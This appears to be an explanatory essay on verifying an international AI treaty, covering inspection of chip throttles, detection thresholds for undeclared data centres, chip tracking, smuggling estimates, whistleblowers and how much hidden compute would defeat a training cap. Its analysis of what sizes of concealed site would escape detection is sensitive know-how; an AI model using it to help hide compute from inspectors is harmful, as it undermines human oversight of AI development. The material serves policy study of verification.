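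Inspection would be easier still if the limit were in a separate device with a chip made on an old process. On its slow setting, Scher and Thiergart's throttle has to carry only 125 KB/s, which a 65 nm chip could easily do. Puschner and colleagues found all ten changes on their 65 nm chip in about 26 hours of imaging and analysis. A small, simple design would also be much easier to vet. The meter on the fast setting would be more demanding because it has to count data arriving at 400 gigabits per second.

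Since imaging destroys the sample, *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining it with "cut-and-choose", which works like the choose-or-keep rule for seals. A factory could make 1,560 throttles for a site that needs 780, and the inspectors would pick half at random to take apart. If five were altered, the inspectors would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one. If only one was altered, the chance would be 50%. They would still have to recognise an altered throttle when they saw it. Imaging and analysing 780 chips at 26 hours each would take four microscopes about seven months.

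## Finding hardware that was never declared

Examiners can only take apart throttles on chips they have been shown, so inspectors also need a way to find undeclared AI chips.

Nobody has a full list of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assembles the best public figures, mostly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI computing. Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

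These chip counts measure computing power, so a chip that works 2.5 times as fast as an Nvidia H100 counts as 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, which is a quarter of the world total only if that total is also in H100-equivalents.

Matching a chip to an owner also does not give inspectors the address they need. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures, its researchers infer who has Nvidia's chips from sales revenue and analysts' estimates of each large customer's share. This method shows only roughly who bought the chips.

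Koopmanschap and Barten took addresses from Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres, which then covered 15% of the 20.2 million. The catalogue has grown quickly since its launch in November 2025, when it held 13 American sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By 3 December 2026 it covered about 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79% (Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the catalogue). Epoch AI had no right to enter any building and used news reports, building permits and commercial satellite images. But it puts the capacity of the catalogue's 99 sites at 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts (MW) each, and their owners had mostly not tried to hide them.

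### Cooling plant, power and the size of the building

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch AI's staff therefore look for cooling equipment around the walls or on the roof, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Factories and warehouses may have one of these features but seldom have all three.

Undeclared hardware is harder to spot at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW and would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat usually takes cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs the kind of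 cooling equipment that hospitals and hotels use. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records also make large data centres easier to find than small ones. A data centre's demand stays almost flat day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility can see a steady 10 MW customer, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have flat demand. The United States alone has a great many steady loads of 0.1 MW. Unlike satellite observation, this method needs the cooperation of utilities, which under a treaty might answer to the government under suspicion.

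### The test behind the 10 MW threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided the owner is not hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The main evidence for this figure is a test of a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

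Four misses out of four are consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 53%. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold comes from a single piece of open research, that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may already be able to find them.

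Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. If a program scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, someone would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms. Even a large data centre may lack obvious outward signs. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

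The threshold is a limit on heat, so the computing power it corresponds to rises as chips become more efficient. If the next generation of chips did twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents and look the same from above.

### Deliberate concealment

All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten no longer rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They call this the least investigated part of their analysis. Baker and colleagues expect that a well-hidden data centre with strict secrecy would be hard to find through inspections of suspect sites, satellite images and public information. Neither group gives a detection rate, but a staged search, in which one team hides a mock site and another looks for it, could produce one.

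Larger undeclared clusters are still harder to hide. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 150 to 200 MW and constant hands-on maintenance. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a 100,000-chip cluster would have one about every half hour. Some interruptions need only a restart, but others need a technician to replace or clean a part, so the site would need permanent staff.

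A large undeclared data centre would also need about as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to plants that use a similar amount of power, and they suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to confirm that it really is a smelter. That would be tedious, but the number of such plants is limited.

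### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, mainly because training across small sites is improving. A treaty might therefore have to cover sites of around 5,000 chips, half the size that outsiders can reliably detect. A chip tracked since manufacture is no harder to find in a small building.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips is unusually narrow. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced AI processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could record each chip as it left and follow it through testing to a monitored data centre. American inspectors did something similar at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk.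 Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory could not make frontier chips today and that the parties could halt production as a last resort.

Tracking also has to cover chips that leave service. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for an unmonitored site. At the illustrative failure rate of 5% a year used earlier for repairs, about a million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would break each year, as many as are now unaccounted for.

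The factories would be easy to control only after the United States and China had agreed to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes control as easy because every relevant company is in one of those two countries or in a country under the influence of one of them. But Chinese companies make AI chips in Chinese factories, so American inspectors would need access there, and Chinese inspectors would want the same in Taiwan and the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how either side would check the other's tracking.

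Tracking also doesn't cover chips that left the factory before it began. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Plan A* scenario includes a US-China agreement, estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 30 sites at the 10 MW threshold. The underlying estimate, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Plan A*, is that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says its members had different intuitions about this and that it remains substantially uncertain.

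Past smuggling suggests that 98.5% is optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of 20.2 million, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to go missing. A Chinese government that joined a treaty in good faith could find and declare many of these chips. But the sellers' records would not lead a foreign inspector to them, and a government that meant to cheat would already have chips it could leave undeclared.

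Hidden chips wear out, though slowly. At 5% a year, about 81% would still work after four years.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Finding chips that no record covers requires informants or spying. Using indictments and investigative journalism, Epoch AI has documented nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, a little under half its median estimate of the total.

Older violations came to light in a similar way. American satellites found an enormous illegal Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. An Iranian opposition group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. A defection did much to expose Iraq's biological weapons, and the OPCW learned of undeclared cylinders in Syria through interviews. Satellites seem to have been most useful for finding very large objects, and human sources for finding the rest, but these examples include only violations that someone discovered.

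Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well and note that they have strong precedent. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says that its draft treaty would reward and protect researchers who report secret projects. It argues that a frontier training run spread over unregistered sites would need tens of thousands of them, each visited by technicians, and that no organiser could be sure everyone would stay silent. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a single small site would be harder to expose because it employs few people and leaves few traces.

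How much this helps depends on how likely each person is to talk. If 200 people know about a site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 18%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the chance of an insider exposing a secret site can be even lower. The programme employed tens of thousands of people for about 15 years before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western governments their first detailed account of it. Assuming an average of 20,000 staff, that is one such defection in 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret site with 200 staff would have about a 0.07% chance of exposure each year. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, so the rate should be higher in most countries today, but a government building a secret data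 centre would presumably choose its staff carefully and watch them. The absence of insider reports is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is hidden, although a credible report would be very strong evidence that something is.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and make human sources more important. The CIA recruits such sources, so it has an interest in the second claim, but the worry about false leads is reasonable. An inspectorate with a tip line would have to expect some tips meant to waste its time.

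### What hidden hardware does to a bandwidth cap

A hidden site would have no throttles, so the times below show how long it would take to train a model by itself. They follow from MIRI's figure of two years for 16 H100s to perform $10^{24}$ operations, and assume that the chips run at full speed. Meta's run used nearly three times as many chip-hours as this method gives.

| Hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Detection if nobody hides it | Time for $10^{24}$ operations | Time for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B |
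|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Very likely | 3 hours | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Likely | 1.2 days | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unlikely | 12 days | 15 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very unlikely | 4 months | 13 years |

A cap meant to prevent training runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B would probably still work if a hidden site had 100 chips, and perhaps if it had 1,000. It would fail if the site had 10,000, which is about the size at which outsiders start to notice unconcealed sites. If the cap were $10^{24}$ operations, even 100 hidden chips would be too many.

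Reinforcement learning further lowers the tolerable amount of hidden computing. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, hiding about 5% of a developer's computing might be enough to undermine a limit on communication, although other verification measures would make this harder. For a developer with 100,000 declared chips, 5% is 5,000 chips, which is again too few for satellites to detect reliably.

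Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford. They deliberately assume the worst about training across small sites, so a treaty must cover small data centres as well as large ones. They still judge that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, though not today. Their scheme relies on special verification hardware in the data centres and a shared data centre that both sides have checked. They think satellites and intelligence can show the broad shape of a rival's investments but are of limited use for learning what its computers do.

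Koopmanschap and Barten also expect monitoring to work for chips already in the system, but they are less hopeful about chips outside it. Five years of preparation could shrink the untracked share if governments tracked new chips throughout. If the world's stock grew tenfold in that time and every new chip had a known location, today's million untraced H100-equivalents would fall from 5% of the total to 0.5%. That would help enforce rules that depend on shares, such as the 5% in reinforcement learning, but not a fixed limit on operations, because the million would still be untraced.

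A challenge inspection cannot reach a site that nobody has located, so it can only confirm a lead. In principle, inspectors could instead visit every candidate site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. If three inspectors spent a day at each, visiting them all once a year would take 5 to 18 inspectors. Visiting the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW would take 130 to 400 inspectors, who would still miss any hidden data centre because it would not be on their list.

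MIRI expects that inspectors who entered one part of a secret network might find evidence that exposed the rest. They would still need a satellite image, a sales record or a person to lead them to the first site.
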